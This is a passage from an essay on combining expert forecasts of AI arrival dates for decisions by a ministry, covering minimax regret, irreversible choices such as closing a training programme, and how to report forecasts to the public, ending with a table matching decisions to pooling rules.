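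Ord has also criticised people who choose plans to minimise regret. Someone may avoid a long project because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made it pointless, but feeling foolish doesn't show that the decision was wrong. Formal minimax regret is less one-sided because it includes the regret of skipping a project that would have succeeded, but it can still rule out good projects. With a 20% chance of being too late, a book is worth writing if success would be worth more than 1.25 times the effort. Under minimax regret, success would have to be worth more than twice the effort, which is again the threshold for even odds.

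Several readers disputed how much weight long projects deserve. One critic agreed that forecasts should cover a wide range of dates but argued that most people should still focus on early arrival. The critic gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. The critic argued that the same effort may achieve more if it is aimed at early arrival, because fewer people work on those scenarios now, the near future is easier to plan for, and early arrival is more dangerous. The critic also expected work aimed at early arrival to be more useful if AI came late than work aimed at late arrival would be if AI came early.

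Another reader doubted that last point, because AI companies have used the prospect of early arrival to justify pushing ahead. A third questioned whether people concerned about AI risk hedge enough, since they have no plan for many of their research projects if AI arrives before the work is finished.

Ord and the first critic disagree mainly about how much a year of work achieves in each scenario, which no pooling rule can determine. If the ministry thinks a unit of spending does three times as much good when AI arrives early, it should multiply the early benefits by three in the calculation. It should not account for this by choosing a rule that gives a higher probability for 2030, because it might then count the same consideration twice, in the forecast and in the benefits.

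### Decisions that can't be undone

Suppose the ministry is considering closing a university training programme because AI will soon do the work. Closing it saves 20 if the milestone arrives by 2040 and loses 50 if it doesn't, so closure is worthwhile only if the probability of arrival by then is above 71%. The linear pool gives 33% and the other rules give less, so none of them supports closure, and only A's forecast of 80% is high enough to justify it.

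Even A has a reason to wait. If the milestone has not arrived by 2030, A's probability of arrival by 2040 falls from 80% to 60%, and A would want to keep the programme open. If it has arrived, the ministry can close the programme in 2030, having lost only a few years' savings. When a choice is permanent and the next few years could change an expert's mind, the ministry should compare acting now with acting later as well as with doing nothing.

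This doesn't always favour delay. Waiting until 2030 to buy the safeguard would defeat its purpose, so not buying it is the choice that can't be undone.

### What to tell the public

No single threshold suits a public summary, because its readers face different decisions. Ord warns that people will treat a named year as a deadline, and that if it passes without incident they may dismiss whoever named it. Ord suggests telling policymakers instead that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. One reader proposed giving three or five percentiles, like the test score ranges that American universities publish for admitted students. Another thought most people would find three numbers more confusing than one or two.

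The median pool suits a short public statement because one exaggerated answer can't control the result. For the example panel, the statement could say that the median forecast is a 5% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2060, that the answers for 2060 range from 0% to 95%, and that one expert in five thinks the milestone will never arrive. It should also give the highest answer for 2030, 50%, because readers who have to prepare for early arrival need it and the median doesn't show it.

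The table below matches each kind of decision to a pooling rule. The rules are defaults for a panel with no track record, and good evidence about which experts to trust should override them.

| Decision | Rule to start from | Check | Main risk of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early hedge, such as the safeguard | Linear pool for the date by which the hedge must work | Find the weight at which the highest answer stops changing the decision (8% for A), and ask for that expert's reasons | Paying for a hedge because of one unfounded answer, or missing evidence that the experts hold separately |
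| Long project, such as the training reform or the treaty | Linear pool for the completion date, with "never" reported separately | See whether the other rules fall on the same side of the threshold | Confusing "never" with late arrival, or dropping a good project for fear of wasted effort |
| One-off irreversible choice, such as closing the programme | Linear pool, with the result under each expert's forecast beside it | Compare acting now with acting after the next few years' evidence | Making a permanent choice on a forecast that would soon have changed |
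| Public headline | Median pool for two or three dates, with the range and the number of "never" answers | Compare it with the linear pool, and show separate groups separately | Hiding a serious chance of early arrival, or turning a wide forecast into a single year |
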